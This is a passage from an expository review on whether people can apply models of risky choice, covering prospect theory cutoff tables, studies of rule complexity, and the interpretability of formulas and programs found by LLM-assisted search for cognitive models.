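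For the running pair, a 50% chance of $20 or $9 for sure, the steps are:

1. Raise the prize to the power 0.88: 20^0.88 ≈ 13.96.
2. Raise the chance of winning to the power 0.61: 0.5^0.61 ≈ 0.6552.
3. Do the same for the chance of getting nothing, also 50%, and add the two: 0.6552 + 0.6552 = 1.3104.
4. Raise that sum to the power 1/0.61: 1.3104^1.639 ≈ 1.5576.
5. Divide step 2 by step 4 to get the decision weight: 0.6552 / 1.5576 ≈ 0.4206.
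6. Multiply the weight by step 1 to get the gamble's value: 0.4206 × 13.96 ≈ 5.87.
7. Find the value of the sure amount: 9^0.88 ≈ 6.91.

The sure $9 has the higher value, so the rule favors it, although the gamble has the higher expected value ($10).

Most of this work is avoidable. The rule favors the gamble over a sure amount s when w(p) × x^0.88 is greater than s^0.88. Rearranging gives

x / s > (1 / w(p))^(1/0.88)

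The right-hand side depends only on the chance of winning, so a person can calculate it once for each chance and write it down. The last column gives the equivalent cutoff for expected value.

| Chance of winning | Gamble if the prize is more than this many times the sure amount | Cutoff for expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.75 | 10 |
| 25% | 4.07 | 4 |
| 50% | 2.68 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.47 | 1.11 |

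To use the table for the running pair, a person divides 20 by 9, gets about 2.2, sees that this is below 2.68, and takes the $9. If the chance of winning were 90%, the threshold would be 1.47, and the person would take the gamble because 2.2 is above it.

The table also shows predictions that would be hard to get from the formula without trying several numbers. According to the theory, people will value a 10% chance of a prize at more than its expected value, a 25% chance at about its expected value, and a 50% or 90% chance at less than its expected value.

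As a complete statement of the rule, though, the table is longer than the formula, because it needs a row for every possible chance. Estimating between rows introduces errors. For a 15% chance, a straight line between the first two rows gives a cutoff of 5.86, while the formula gives 5.39. The table also shows only which option the rule favors. Most choice models use the difference in value to predict how often each option is chosen, and that difference grows with the stakes. The difference is about 1.0 for the running pair but 7.9 if both amounts are ten times larger, so the model would predict a more lopsided split for the larger amounts. A reader of the table could not tell the two cases apart, because the ratio of prize to sure amount is the same in both.

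### Hard operations and intermediate results

Programs that search for formulas often measure readability by size. For example, *GESR* (2026) counts the nodes in a diagram of the formula, and *GENSR* (2026) counts its tokens. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested how well size and other features predict whether people can work with a formula.

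In one study, 334 people, mostly reached through universities and social media, answered multiple-choice questions about a set of 1,000 generated formulas. Half the questions were about a formula's output or its graph. One asked for the value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. This is easy for anyone who remembers that the cosine of 3.14 is about −1, which makes the answer 41 / −1, or −41. The other half were about properties such as whether the output stays within limits as one variable changes.

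The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence to get a score out of 100, then fitted an equation to it:

score = 79.1 − 0.2a − 0.5b − 3.4c − 4.5d

Here a is the number of symbols, b the number of operations, c the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, and d the number of times one such operation is applied directly to another, as in the sine of a square root. One extra non-arithmetic operation lowers the score as much as 17 extra symbols do.

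The prospect theory value of a gamble has 19 symbols and 9 operations, 5 of which are powers. The equation gives it a score of 79.1 − 3.8 − 4.5 − 17.0 = 53.8. A formula of the same length with only basic arithmetic would score 70.8. These numbers are rough, because the equation explains only about half of the variation in scores and combines people's accuracy with their confidence. But they suggest that a search program that minimizes length will sometimes choose a formula with powers over a longer one that people would find easier to use. *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012) also reports that people gave different ratings to expressions of the same size and found nested ones harder to interpret.

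Even easy operations become difficult when a person has to remember the result of one while doing another. Blum and Vempala (2020), in *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model*, propose a way to count this work for someone who has no pencil or calculator. Their imagined person has a large long-term memory, which is slow to fill but quick to read, and a short-term memory that holds only two or three items, such as digits or words. The model has two costs:

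- **Preparation (PREP)** is the cost of learning the procedure and memorizing whatever it needs.
- **Processing (PROC)** is the number of times the person reads from long-term memory, plus the number of times they read from or write to short-term memory, while handling one input.

Blum and Vempala developed the model for passwords that people can work out from a website's name. In one scheme, the person memorizes a digit for each letter of the alphabet and replaces each letter in the name with its digit. Looking up a digit takes 1 unit of effort in the model, and each letter takes 3 units including the lookup, so a five-letter name takes 15. Memorizing the digits takes about an hour, half of it spent on later rehearsals.

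In this model, a person who can do two procedures separately may be unable to combine them, because they have nowhere to keep the result of the first. By step 4 of the prospect theory calculation, for example, a person working mentally would need to remember 13.96 and 0.6552 while raising 1.3104 to a power, which is far more than three digits. A table with whole-number cutoffs would avoid this problem. With a cutoff of 3 for a 50% chance, the person multiplies 9 by 3 and compares the result, 27, with the prize of 20.

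Blum and Vempala also argue that computer algorithms are usually compared by how the work they require grows for very large inputs, which is unsuitable for people because they only handle small ones. A person checking whether 91 is prime will find it easier to try a few small divisors than to use an algorithm that would be faster for enormous numbers. Blum and Vempala's counts don't predict how often people will make mistakes, so they can't replace a test.

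### Rules that depend on what happened before

Some rules about behavior also require a person to keep track of events. To apply the rule "people switch after two losses in a row", a person has to know how many losses have just occurred. In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) measured the burden of such rules with 275 participants, mostly undergraduates.

The computer displayed a series of random letters, and participants followed a written rule to respond to each with a letter. They had to get all 20 responses right to earn the reward. After trying 14 rules, they stated how much extra pay they would need to use each one again instead of typing the same letter every time. The average amount is the rule's cost. The table shows five of the rules, with participants' responses as x and y and the computer's letters as a and b.

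| Rule | Cost | Average time | Participants who made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type x until a appears, then y for the rest of the round | $0.69 | 15 s | 1% |
| Type x until b appears, then y until a appears, then start over | $1.00 | 57 s | 8% |
| Type x until b has appeared three times, then y until a appears, then start over | $1.23 | 49 s | 7% |
| Switch between x and y after a, then b, then b again, then a, then start over | $1.73 | 74 s | 16% |
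| The second rule, with its two switches written out twice | $1.79 | 73 s | 9% |

Oprea describes each rule as a set of states and transitions. States are the separate situations a person can be in while following the rule, and transitions are the events that move the person between them. An extra state added about $0.24 to the cost and 9 seconds to the time. An extra transition, beyond the one that each state needs, added about $0.12 to the cost and no measurable time. Rules that ended in a permanent state cost less, since participants could then stop concentrating.

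The number of states is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. The third rule has as many states and transitions as the fourth in this description, but it cost $0.50 less. Participants could keep a simple count of the b's for the third rule, but had to follow a new instruction each time for the fourth.

The second and last rules always produce the same responses. Participants could have ignored the repetition and used the short version, but they wanted 79 cents more to use the long one. A rule's wording can therefore make it harder to use even when the wording doesn't change the responses.

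Mistakes were a poor guide to how burdensome people found a rule. The median participant made a mistake on only one of the 14 rules, and people made fewer mistakes on the most burdensome rule than on several less burdensome ones. A simulation score would not reflect most of this burden, so a test should also record how long people take.

One group of 54 participants had a task more like forward simulation. They saw all 20 of the computer's letters at once and had to work out the final response without typing the earlier ones. This raised the average cost by $0.30 and the time by 17 seconds but did not produce more mistakes.

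Practice helped people mostly with the exact rule they had practiced. Over ten repetitions of one of the two most costly rules, the average time fell by about a third. Among people who had made almost no mistakes at the start, the cost fell by $0.48, as much as if the rule had lost two states. When Oprea replaced the letters but kept the structure, half of the saving in cost and almost all of the saving in time disappeared. Someone who has practiced a choice rule on gambles may similarly need to relearn it for questions about insurance.

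### The shortest rule and the rule people read

Formal complexity better predicts how hard a rule is to learn from examples. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, studied concepts made from yes-or-no features and defined a concept's Boolean complexity as the number of features in the shortest equivalent formula, counting repeats.

The rule "large and dark, or large and not dark" means "large", which mentions one feature, so its complexity is 1. The rule "large and dark, or neither large nor dark" has no shorter equivalent and mentions features four times, so its complexity is 4.

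Feldman's participants briefly saw drawings of amoebas sorted into members and non-members of an invented species, then had to sort the same drawings themselves. The experiment covered 41 types of concept with three or four features, and performance fell as Boolean complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller group was labeled as the species. Together, the two factors explained about half of the variation in performance. In the commentary *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but asked how far it applies beyond such simple concepts.

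Oprea's result is consistent with Feldman's because the tasks were different. Feldman's participants had to find a pattern, and patterns with a short description were easier to learn. Oprea's participants already had a rule in words, and most seem to have followed it as written without looking for a shorter one. Researchers should therefore state a discovered rule in its simplest wording, since readers probably won't simplify it themselves.

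### New concepts, names and recursion

A rule can also be hard to use because it uses ideas the reader doesn't already have. Lage, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019) with decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. The rules described which foods or medicines suited an imaginary alien in particular circumstances, so participants could not rely on what they knew about people.

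The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of terms in each line's output, how often relevant terms appeared, and how many new concepts the rules contained. A new concept is a combination of conditions that may recur in several rules, such as "a chance below 25% of a prize above $50" in a rule about gambles. The table shows the extra time people took to answer correctly, with a range where the food and medicine versions differed.

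| Feature | Extra time for each one added | Range tested | Extra time over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1.0–1.2 s | 2 to 10 | 8–9 s |
| Output terms per line | 1.6–2.4 s | 2 to 5 | 5–7 s |
| New concepts | about 6 s | 1 to 5 | about 24 s |
| Appearances of relevant terms | 0.9–1.9 s | 2 to 5 | 3–6 s |

New concepts had the clearest effect, which was significant in both versions. The effects of length were significant in only one version after a strict correction for multiple tests, and the effect of repeated terms was significant in neither.

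None of the four features significantly changed accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules probably slowed them down rather than causing more mistakes. They also excluded more than half of the 900 people they recruited, mainly for failing practice questions. This removed the people who found the rules hardest, so a less selective sample might have made more mistakes.

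When the rules defined each new concept once and then referred to it by name, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer than when the rules wrote out the conditions in full each time. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may prefer reading one long line to looking up a definition elsewhere. They propose testing whether names help more when the concept is familiar or comes up often.

The researchers who disguised a family tree as a chemistry puzzle also tested the effect of familiar names in a companion experiment. In it, 78 cognitive science students read short logic programs and answered seven questions about each. The programs defined a grandfather, a grandparent, a great-grandparent and an ancestor, but called each of these relations "p". Some students saw programs that used the words "mother" and "father", while others saw the same programs with "q1" and "q2" instead.

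Students understood the programs better with the familiar words. This doesn't show that familiar words make the steps easier to follow, because anyone who recognized the grandparent relation could answer from their knowledge of families without following the program. Students who correctly named the relation also answered more questions correctly, but stronger students would probably do better at both. Asking students to name the relation before they answered did not help.

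Some versions also defined a parent separately, as a mother or father. This reduces the great-grandparent program from eight rules, one for each sequence of mothers and fathers, to one rule plus the definition of a parent. But the extra concept didn't help in general. The only sign of a benefit was for the great-grandparent program with unfamiliar names, when students answered the questions before naming the relation, and that result was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

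The students had the most difficulty with the program for an ancestor, which in plain words is:

*X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y.*

Only 32 of the 78 students named this relation correctly, and their scores on it were the lowest of the four. Everyone saw it last, so fatigue may have contributed. But it is also hard because its definition is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself. To check whether someone is an ancestor, a person may have to apply the definition again to each of that individual's children, then to each grandchild, and keep track of which branches they have tried. The amount of work depends on the size of the family tree, not on the length of the definition.

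A short formula can be hard to use when a person has to apply it many times, as is often the case with rules about learning. Suppose that after each round, people's estimate of a gamble's payoff moves a tenth of the way toward what the gamble just paid. The rule fits in one short sentence, but a person needs 20 updates to find the estimate after 20 rounds. Some short rules also produce results over many rounds that nobody could foresee.

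### Simplifying a rule and measuring the cost

The prospect theory table is short because, once someone has calculated the cutoffs, the choice depends only on the chance of winning and the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. These two variables interact, since the same ratio can favor the gamble at one chance of winning and the sure amount at another, but a single column of cutoffs is enough to show this. With more interacting variables, tables quickly become too large. If the losing outcome paid a smaller prize instead of nothing, the cutoff would also depend on the ratio between the two prizes, and a table with five values of each variable would need 25 entries. A choice between two gambles that each have two possible payoffs involves four payoffs and two probabilities. Even after converting the payoffs to ratios, five values of each variable would make 3,125 combinations.

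When the variables do not interact, an integer scoring rule may be a better solution. This is a linear model with small whole numbers as weights, so that a person can use it by adding up points. Suppose an invented model predicts that most people will gamble if a total exceeds 1.2. It adds 1.62 if the prize is more than three times the sure amount, adds 0.83 if the chance of winning is at least 50%, and subtracts 0.79 if the gamble can lose money. Dividing these weights by 0.8 and rounding gives this version:

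- Prize more than three times the sure amount: 2 points
- Chance of winning at least 50%: 1 point
- Gamble can lose money: −1 point
- Predict that most people will gamble if the total is 2 or more.

The two versions give the same prediction for all eight combinations of the three conditions, but rounding loses some detail. In the original, a gamble that meets only the first condition totals 1.62 and one that meets all three totals 1.66. Both get 2 points under the scoring rule, so it can't predict different choice rates for them.

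Scoring rules still need to be tested for ease of use, even though they look easy to use. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 method by Ustun and Rudin as an example of regression meant to be simulatable, and note that Ustun and Rudin did not justify this with tests on people.

Another remedy is to keep track of information for the user. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice* (Banovetz and Oprea, 2023), participants repeatedly chose between options with uncertain payoffs. The best strategy required them to keep track of past events, and most people used a simpler one. When the computer organized those events for them, they switched to the best one. A simulation test could provide a running count of wins and losses.

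To find out what is lost by simplifying a rule, a researcher can first check how often the simplified version gives the same answer as the original. Pairing a $20 prize at each of the four chances in the table with every whole-dollar sure amount from $1 to $19 gives 76 problems for this check. The second row below shows the rule with its cutoffs rounded to 7, 4, 3 and 1.5. The third shows the invented rule from earlier, in which most people take a sure amount worth at least a third of the prize, whatever the chance of winning.

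| Version of the rule | Same answer as the prospect theory formula |
|---|---|
| Exact table | 76 of 76 |
| Rounded table | 75 of 76 (99%) |
| One cutoff for every chance | 62 of 76 (82%) |

Rounding changes one answer. In a choice between a 50% chance of $20 and a sure $7, the formula favors the gamble and the rounded table favors the $7. Ignoring the chance of winning changes 14 answers, half of them in problems where that chance is 90%. These results depend on the choice of problems, and both simplifications would change a larger share of the answers in a set of only close decisions.

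*Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber et al., 2026) applies a similar check to descriptions in words. Its method describes a formula at up to five levels of detail, from the general direction of each effect to a full account of every term. It then extracts a formula from the description and compares that formula's output with the original's on 200 inputs. If the outputs don't match closely enough, the method tries again and eventually moves to a more detailed level. A description that passes this check preserves what the formula does, but it can still be too difficult for people to use.

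A simpler rule that sometimes disagrees with prospect theory might still predict people's choices just as well, because prospect theory makes mistakes of its own. The researcher should therefore also test both rules against observed choices on problems that neither was fitted to, to see how much accuracy, if any, the simpler rule loses.

People can reproduce a formula's answers more often with a rounded table than with the formula itself, even though the table is slightly wrong. Suppose people apply the original formula correctly on 60% of problems and the rounded table correctly on 95%. If their mistakes are equally common on every problem, people with the table will match the original formula about 94% of the time, compared with 60% for people with the formula.

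## Are the equations and programs found by automated search understood?

Researchers who find models by automated search can usually explain them, but nobody seems to have tested whether other people can use them. The search now produces formulas and short programs that predict choices as well as the best hand-made theories, or better. Researchers call these models interpretable because the code is short, the parameters are few or the mechanism looks familiar, but a model can meet all three criteria without people being able to apply it to a new case.

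### How the two kinds of search work

Symbolic regression starts with a population of candidate formulas. Each formula is a tree whose nodes are operations, variables and constants. The search favors formulas that predict well for their size, and makes new ones by swapping branches between two formulas or changing a single node. More accurate formulas are usually larger, so the search returns a series of formulas, each the most accurate it found for its size.

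In program search, a large language model writes candidate rules as computer code. A computer fits each program's parameters to people's choices and scores its predictions. The language model then receives some of the best programs so far and tries to improve on them. Programs can store information from one round to the next, so they suit tasks in which people learn from rewards.

Many of these searches score models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of how badly the model predicts, so lower scores are better. With 100 choices, each parameter adds about 4.6 points. A program can contain any amount of arithmetic without raising the penalty, as long as the arithmetic adds no parameters.

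### The formulas found for choices13k

*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* combined the two methods. Its formulas evolved in the usual way, but a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also revised the best ones and proposed new ones. The table shows five of the nine formulas the search found for 8,931 problems from choices13k. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

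| Nodes | What the formula does | Typical error | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Compares the gambles' expected values | 16.0 | 77.2% |
| 14 | Expected utility: also raises payoffs to a power | 14.9 | 81.3% |
| 18 | Also raises probabilities to a power | 14.4 | 82.0% |
| 30 | Prospect theory, with a more flexible weighting of probabilities | 14.1 | 82.4% |
| 38 | Compares the gambles twice, with different constants each time | 13.8 | 81.1% |

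The 38-node formula is the best at predicting choice rates, but it picks the majority's option slightly less often than the 14-node formula. If its constants are positive, it works like this:

1. Value both gambles by raising every payoff and probability to a power, multiplying each payoff by its probability, and adding up the results.
2. If gamble B comes out ahead, multiply its lead by a constant. Otherwise, write down zero.
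3. Value both gambles again with a new set of powers.
4. If gamble A comes out ahead this time, multiply its lead by another constant. Otherwise, write down zero.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 4, and convert the difference into a probability of choosing A.

The two comparisons use different powers, so each gamble can win one of them, or neither gamble can win either. If neither wins, the formula predicts an even split.

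To apply the formula, a person would need a calculator that handles powers and the values of ten constants, which the published version leaves as symbols. The running example, a choice between a 50% chance of $20 and $9 for sure, requires computing six powers. A choice between two machines with two possible payoffs each requires 16. Problems in the data take up to 36 numbers to describe, and one with 36 would require 72 powers. The node count is 38 for all of these problems because the formula treats all of a gamble's payoffs as a single variable.

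The resemblance to known theories can also mislead a reader. Prospect theory gives a gamble the same value whether it is labeled A or B, but the 30-node formula has separate constants for each label. If those constants differ, swapping the labels can change the prediction. Someone who recognized prospect theory and used one set of constants for both gambles would then make some wrong predictions. The table of cutoffs that made prospect theory easier to use would also fail, because the cutoff would depend on the size of the stakes as well as their ratio.

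It isn't very surprising that the search found these theories. The instructions described the language model as an expert in behavioral decision models, and its training data very likely included the theories.

The same study also found a rule for a different task that people could probably use in their heads. Its 2,640 participants chose which of two customers to target with a promotion. In one example, the promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 11% and customer B's from 5% to 10%. A four-node formula predicts that people favor the customer with the higher chance after the promotion, which here is customer A. It matched the majority's choice on 86.8% of test problems when participants saw only these chances. This example would make a good diagnostic item because the formula predicts customer A, while targeting customer B adds more expected sales.

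### What program searches have found

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, introduced CogFunSearch, an adaptation of FunSearch, which uses a language model to evolve programs. They applied it to the choices of three species learning which options were rewarded. For each species, the programs it found predicted choices better than the best existing cognitive model. The researchers say the programs "can readily be interpreted" as hypotheses about cognition. In a thread about the work, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal* (2025), one of them explains they chose the final programs mostly for accuracy.

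*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method called GeCCo. It gives a language model a description of the task and some participants' choices, and the language model generates three candidate cognitive models, written as programs. GeCCo scores them, gives the language model the best program so far, and repeats the process for ten rounds in total. The researchers tested GeCCo on decision making, learning, planning and memory, and its models matched or beat the best ones in the literature.

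In the decision task, people chose between two options described by four yes-or-no features. GeCCo's best program had an average BIC of 39.4, compared with 52.0 for the best existing model. Part of that gap comes from the program having fewer parameters, which lowers the BIC penalty. Rmus and colleagues cite the smaller number of parameters, along with links to known strategies and brain signals, as evidence that their programs make sense.

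*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) made simplicity an explicit goal. Its method, DataDIVER, first searches for the most accurate program, then for simpler programs that keep at least 50%, 75% or 90% of that program's improvement over an existing hand-made model. The paper applied the method to five datasets from humans, monkeys, rats and flies.

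The most accurate programs predicted about as well as neural networks overall. On the human data, the average probability they gave to the choice a person actually made was 5.8 percentage points higher than the hand-made model's. On the other datasets, it was 0.5 to 1.4 points higher. But these programs were long and repetitive, and the researchers did not find them easy to interpret. The researchers judged the simplest programs "readily understandable", those in the middle understandable with moderate effort, and the 90% programs often impossible to understand fully.

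Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, introduced DisCo, which checks models as it searches for them. Its Validator rejects programs that use information a person would not have had when choosing. Its Cleaner identifies parameters that rise and fall together across people or hardly vary between them, and prompts the language model to remove or merge them. Researchers often treat a parameter as a measure of something about a person, such as how fast they learn, but neither of two parameters is a clear measure if a change in one can offset a change in the other.

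The table shows DisCo's average BIC when it started from a standard model, compared with the best standard model for each task.

| Task | Standard model | DisCo |
|---|---|---|
| Planning two choices in a row | 255.2 | 221.3 |
| Learning which of three options pays best | 76.1 | 74.5 |
| Recognizing words seen before | 61.8 | 56.0 |

Kwon and colleagues also checked whether parameters were related to other facts about people. In the planning task, one parameter measures how much a person plans ahead. In three representative runs with the Validator, it correlated negatively with age (−0.23 to −0.19) and positively with IQ (0.12 to 0.19), consistent with earlier research.

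### One discovered program, line by line

GeCCo's program for the decision task has five lines. In a hypothetical example with two phones and four reviewers, the first reviewer recommends only phone A, and the other three recommend only phone B. The reviewers are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, respectively, and the program's term for these rates is validity.

The program has two parameters, "discount" and "temperature". Suppose they are 0.5 and 2 for a particular person.

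1. **Find the value of A.** Multiply each recommendation (1 for yes, 0 for no) by the reviewer's validity. Then multiply by 1 for the first reviewer, by the discount for the second, by the discount squared for the third, and so on. Add up the results. Phone A gets 0.9.
2. **Find the value of B in the same way.** Phone B gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.65.
3. **Subtract A from B and multiply by the temperature.** This gives (0.65 − 0.9) × 2 = −0.5.
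4. **Convert the result into the probability of choosing A.** This is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%.
5. **Take the logarithm of the probability of the option the person actually chose.** This line is only for fitting the model, so someone making a prediction can skip it.

With a discount of 0.5, each reviewer outweighs all the later ones combined. A person who only wants to know which phone the program favors therefore needs no arithmetic. They can find the first reviewer who distinguishes between the phones and follow that recommendation, a strategy psychologists call Take the Best.

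With a discount of 1, phone B gets 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1, and the probability of choosing A falls to 8%. The program now weighs reviewers by validity alone, so a person has to add up the values, and also needs a calculator for line 4 to get the probability. How easy the program is to use therefore depends on the fitted parameters and the question, even though the code stays the same length.

Rmus and colleagues say the discount can also produce a third strategy, in which every feature counts equally. In this example, that would take a discount of about 1.14, which makes all four weights close to 0.9. Most readers would not expect something called a "discount" to be above 1.

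The name "temperature" could mislead experts more than beginners. In models of choice, a higher temperature usually makes choices more random, because the formula divides by it. This program multiplies by it, so a higher value makes choices more consistent. Raising it from 2 to 4 raises the probability of choosing A from 62% to 73%. A reader who relied on the usual meaning would predict a decrease, and a counterfactual simulation test would reveal the mistake.

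### Whether anyone else has used the models

Participants in these studies supplied choices for the models to predict. In the parts listed in the table, none of the studies reports asking anyone outside the research team to apply a model to a new case.

| Search | Main evidence that the results are interpretable | Test of whether other people can apply them |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas for choices13k | Few nodes, resemblance to known theories | None |
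| CogFunSearch | The researchers' own analysis | None mentioned in the abstract |
| GeCCo | Few parameters, links to known strategies and brain signals | None among the experiments listed in the introduction |
| DataDIVER | A score for code complexity, the researchers' own reading, predictions confirmed in data | None in the main text |
| DisCo | Distinct parameters, correlations with age and IQ | None (the study did no new research with people) |

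A search needs an automatic measure because it produces too many programs to test each one on people. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), a study of tools that make scrambled software readable, calls human evaluation the gold standard but says it takes too much work at scale. Each DataDIVER search ran for 100,000 steps. But DataDIVER ended with at most 12 programs per dataset, so testing a few of those on people would be feasible.

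### How the substitutes can mislead

DataDIVER's complexity score is Halstead effort, a measure from software engineering. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) also uses it, and gives these definitions:

- Volume = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂)
- Difficulty = (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂)
- Effort = volume × difficulty

Here N₁ is the number of operators in the code, such as plus signs, and N₂ is the number of operands, such as variables and constants. η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of distinct operators and operands.

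The score doesn't depend on which operators a program uses. "Prize × 0.6" and "prize to the power 0.6" each have one operator and two operands, so both have a volume of 4.75, a difficulty of 0.5 and an effort of about 2.4. For a $20 prize, most people can work out that the first is 12, but few could work out without a calculator that the second is about 6.03. The score also ignores comments and organization, as Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge. They had another language model rewrite the simplified programs to be more readable, then checked that the new versions gave the same outputs.

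A small number of distinct parameters doesn't make a model easy to use either. One of DisCo's models for recognizing words has only two parameters. In the standard model it started from, one parameter measures how well a person distinguishes old words from new ones, and the other measures how much evidence they need before calling a word old. To apply either model, a person needs a table of the normal distribution.

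Working through examples also shows that DisCo's version of the model can't describe someone who says yes to more than half of an even mix of old and new words, a limit that Kwon and colleagues don't mention. In the standard model, the second parameter can be negative, which describes people who tend to say yes. DisCo's version first passes this parameter through a function whose output is always between 0 and 1. If the first parameter is 2 and the second is 0, the model predicts that a person says yes to 69% of old words and 7% of new ones, or 38% of an even mix. Lowering the second parameter brings the total closer to 50%, but never above it.

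Kwon and colleagues describe the change only as limiting the effect of extreme values. The change may be one reason DisCo's memory models had a worse average BIC than the standard model (89.9 against 83.5) in another comparison, which fitted and scored every model on each person's full set of answers.

Some programs fit well because they use the very choice they are supposed to predict. The Validator detected one that raised the value of the option the participant had chosen before calculating the probability of that choice. The code is short and looks ordinary, but nobody could use it to predict a new choice without already knowing that choice. When Kwon and colleagues ran GeCCo with the same language model and number of candidates as DisCo, only three of GeCCo's five final models for each task passed their checks, compared with all of DisCo's.

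Checking whether a program's parameters correlate with age and IQ won't necessarily reveal that the program breaks the rules. In one planning run without the Validator, the BIC was 139.7, far better than the usual 221 or so. Kwon and colleagues warn that scores like this may come from rule violations, but the model's planning parameter still correlated with age and IQ.

Even experts can misread a short program. DataDIVER's human data came from a game in which people repeatedly pressed one of four keys to earn between 1 and 100 points. When Kasenberg and colleagues first read the programs for this game, they thought the chosen key's value moved partway toward each new payoff. They then had a computer delete or change one operation at a time and measure the effect on accuracy. This showed that a simpler rule was enough, in which the latest payoff replaces the old value. If a key worth 40 points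 pays 80, for example, a partial update might raise its value to 52, while the simpler rule raises it to 80.

Another substitute is to have a language model explain a program, then check whether the program can be rebuilt from the explanation alone. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) proposed scoring programs this way, but warns that a program a language model can interpret may still be unclear to its intended audience. As with LLM simulators, the language model may have knowledge that those readers lack.

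### Models to analyze instead of running by hand

A scientist might reply that it matters little whether people can calculate a model's predictions in their heads, because computers can do it for them. Scientists need to be able to take the model apart, change it and work out what it implies, and a readable program lets them do that.

DataDIVER provides good evidence for this view. In the four-key game, the simpler rule replaces the chosen key's value with its latest payoff, while the values of the other keys drift toward the recent average reward. Kasenberg and colleagues worked out from this rule that the latest reward should encourage a person to press the same key again, but earlier rewards should encourage switching, because they survive only in the values of the other keys. The data showed this pattern, whereas standard learning models predict that earlier rewards also encourage repetition.

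A second prediction concerned people who press the same key several times and then try another. Under standard models, they are more likely to go back to the first key after a longer run. In two of the discovered programs, a single switch erases the habit. In the data, the chance of going back rose with run length up to about five presses and then fell. The researchers found both patterns by reading and analyzing programs, and a computer corrected their first misreading.

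This is a strong reply for the scientists who do the analysis, but it doesn't show that other scientists could do the same with the published program, since Kasenberg and colleagues knew the method and had written or studied many similar models. A simulation test could also measure whether outside scientists understand the program. Researchers could give them the program and a computer, let them experiment, and then ask them to predict, without running it again, how a change to an earlier reward would affect the next choice. A control group could receive the same data without the program.

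Analyzing a program also can't establish that people's minds work the same way, because different programs can predict the same choices. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences by having 72 people explain their reasoning aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. For each person, GeCCo searched for a model using either the choices alone or the choices and the explanations.

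The explanations improved predictions of held-out choices for about 60% of people, and the average improvement was significant (p = 0.001). Xie and colleagues also sorted the programs into families, such as those that apply conditional rules and those that combine each gamble's payoffs and probabilities before comparing the gambles. For 69.4% of people, the best program came from a different family once the search included their explanations. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since Xie and colleagues don't report how often the family changes when the same search runs twice on the same data.

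## Can researchers say what a neural network has learned about human choice?

Researchers can say part of what a neural network has learned about human choice, usually the part that resembles an existing theory. The rest tends to go unstated, especially the conditions under which each part applies. An articulation here means a statement, in words or a short formula, of what a trained model has learned. A discovered program is its own articulation because people can read the code, but someone has to write one for a network, and other people then need a way to check it.

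### Loosening one assumption at a time

The 2021 study by Peterson and colleagues is the best example for risky choice. They trained a series of networks on the choices13k data, each free to learn more than the one before. The most restricted kept the form of expected utility theory, in which the value of gamble A is

V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ) × pᵢ

where xᵢ is a payoff, pᵢ is its probability and u is the utility curve. A theorist would normally choose a formula for u. Here a small network learned the curve from the data, so the result is close to the best that any theory of this form could do. The next model also learned a curve for the probabilities, as in prospect theory. The least restricted model received every payoff and probability in both gambles and could learn any smooth function of them.

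The table shows how often each model predicted the majority's choice on problems that were not in its training data. The mixture of theories is a later model, described below.

| Model | What it learns from the data | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | One curve for payoffs | 81.41% |
| Neural prospect theory | One curve for payoffs, one for probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, and when to use them | 84.15% |
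| Unconstrained network | Any function of the two gambles | 84.81% |

If accuracy rises when a model drops an assumption, the assumption was probably wrong. Another model could assign a gamble any value, as long as that value didn't depend on the other gamble. It had a lower squared error than neural prospect theory, but letting the two gambles affect each other's value reduced the error more than any earlier step. This indicates that the value people put on a gamble depends on the alternative. The finding counts against every theory that values gambles separately, including prospect theory, but it isn't enough to predict what people will choose in any particular problem.

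Peterson and colleagues used another set of networks to narrow down what prospect theory misses. These networks still multiplied each payoff's utility by a probability weight and added up the results, but the utility and weighting curves could change from problem to problem. Letting the utility curve depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble helped only slightly. Letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped a lot, and letting the weighting curve depend on the probabilities in both added a little more. So prospect theory seems to fall short mostly because how much people value a payoff depends on the other payoffs available.

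### What the mixture of theories put into words

Peterson and colleagues then looked for the kinds of problem on which the classic theories did worse than the unconstrained network. Two kinds stood out: problems with a dominated gamble, where every outcome of one gamble is worse than every outcome of the other, and problems that set a likely loss against high uncertainty.

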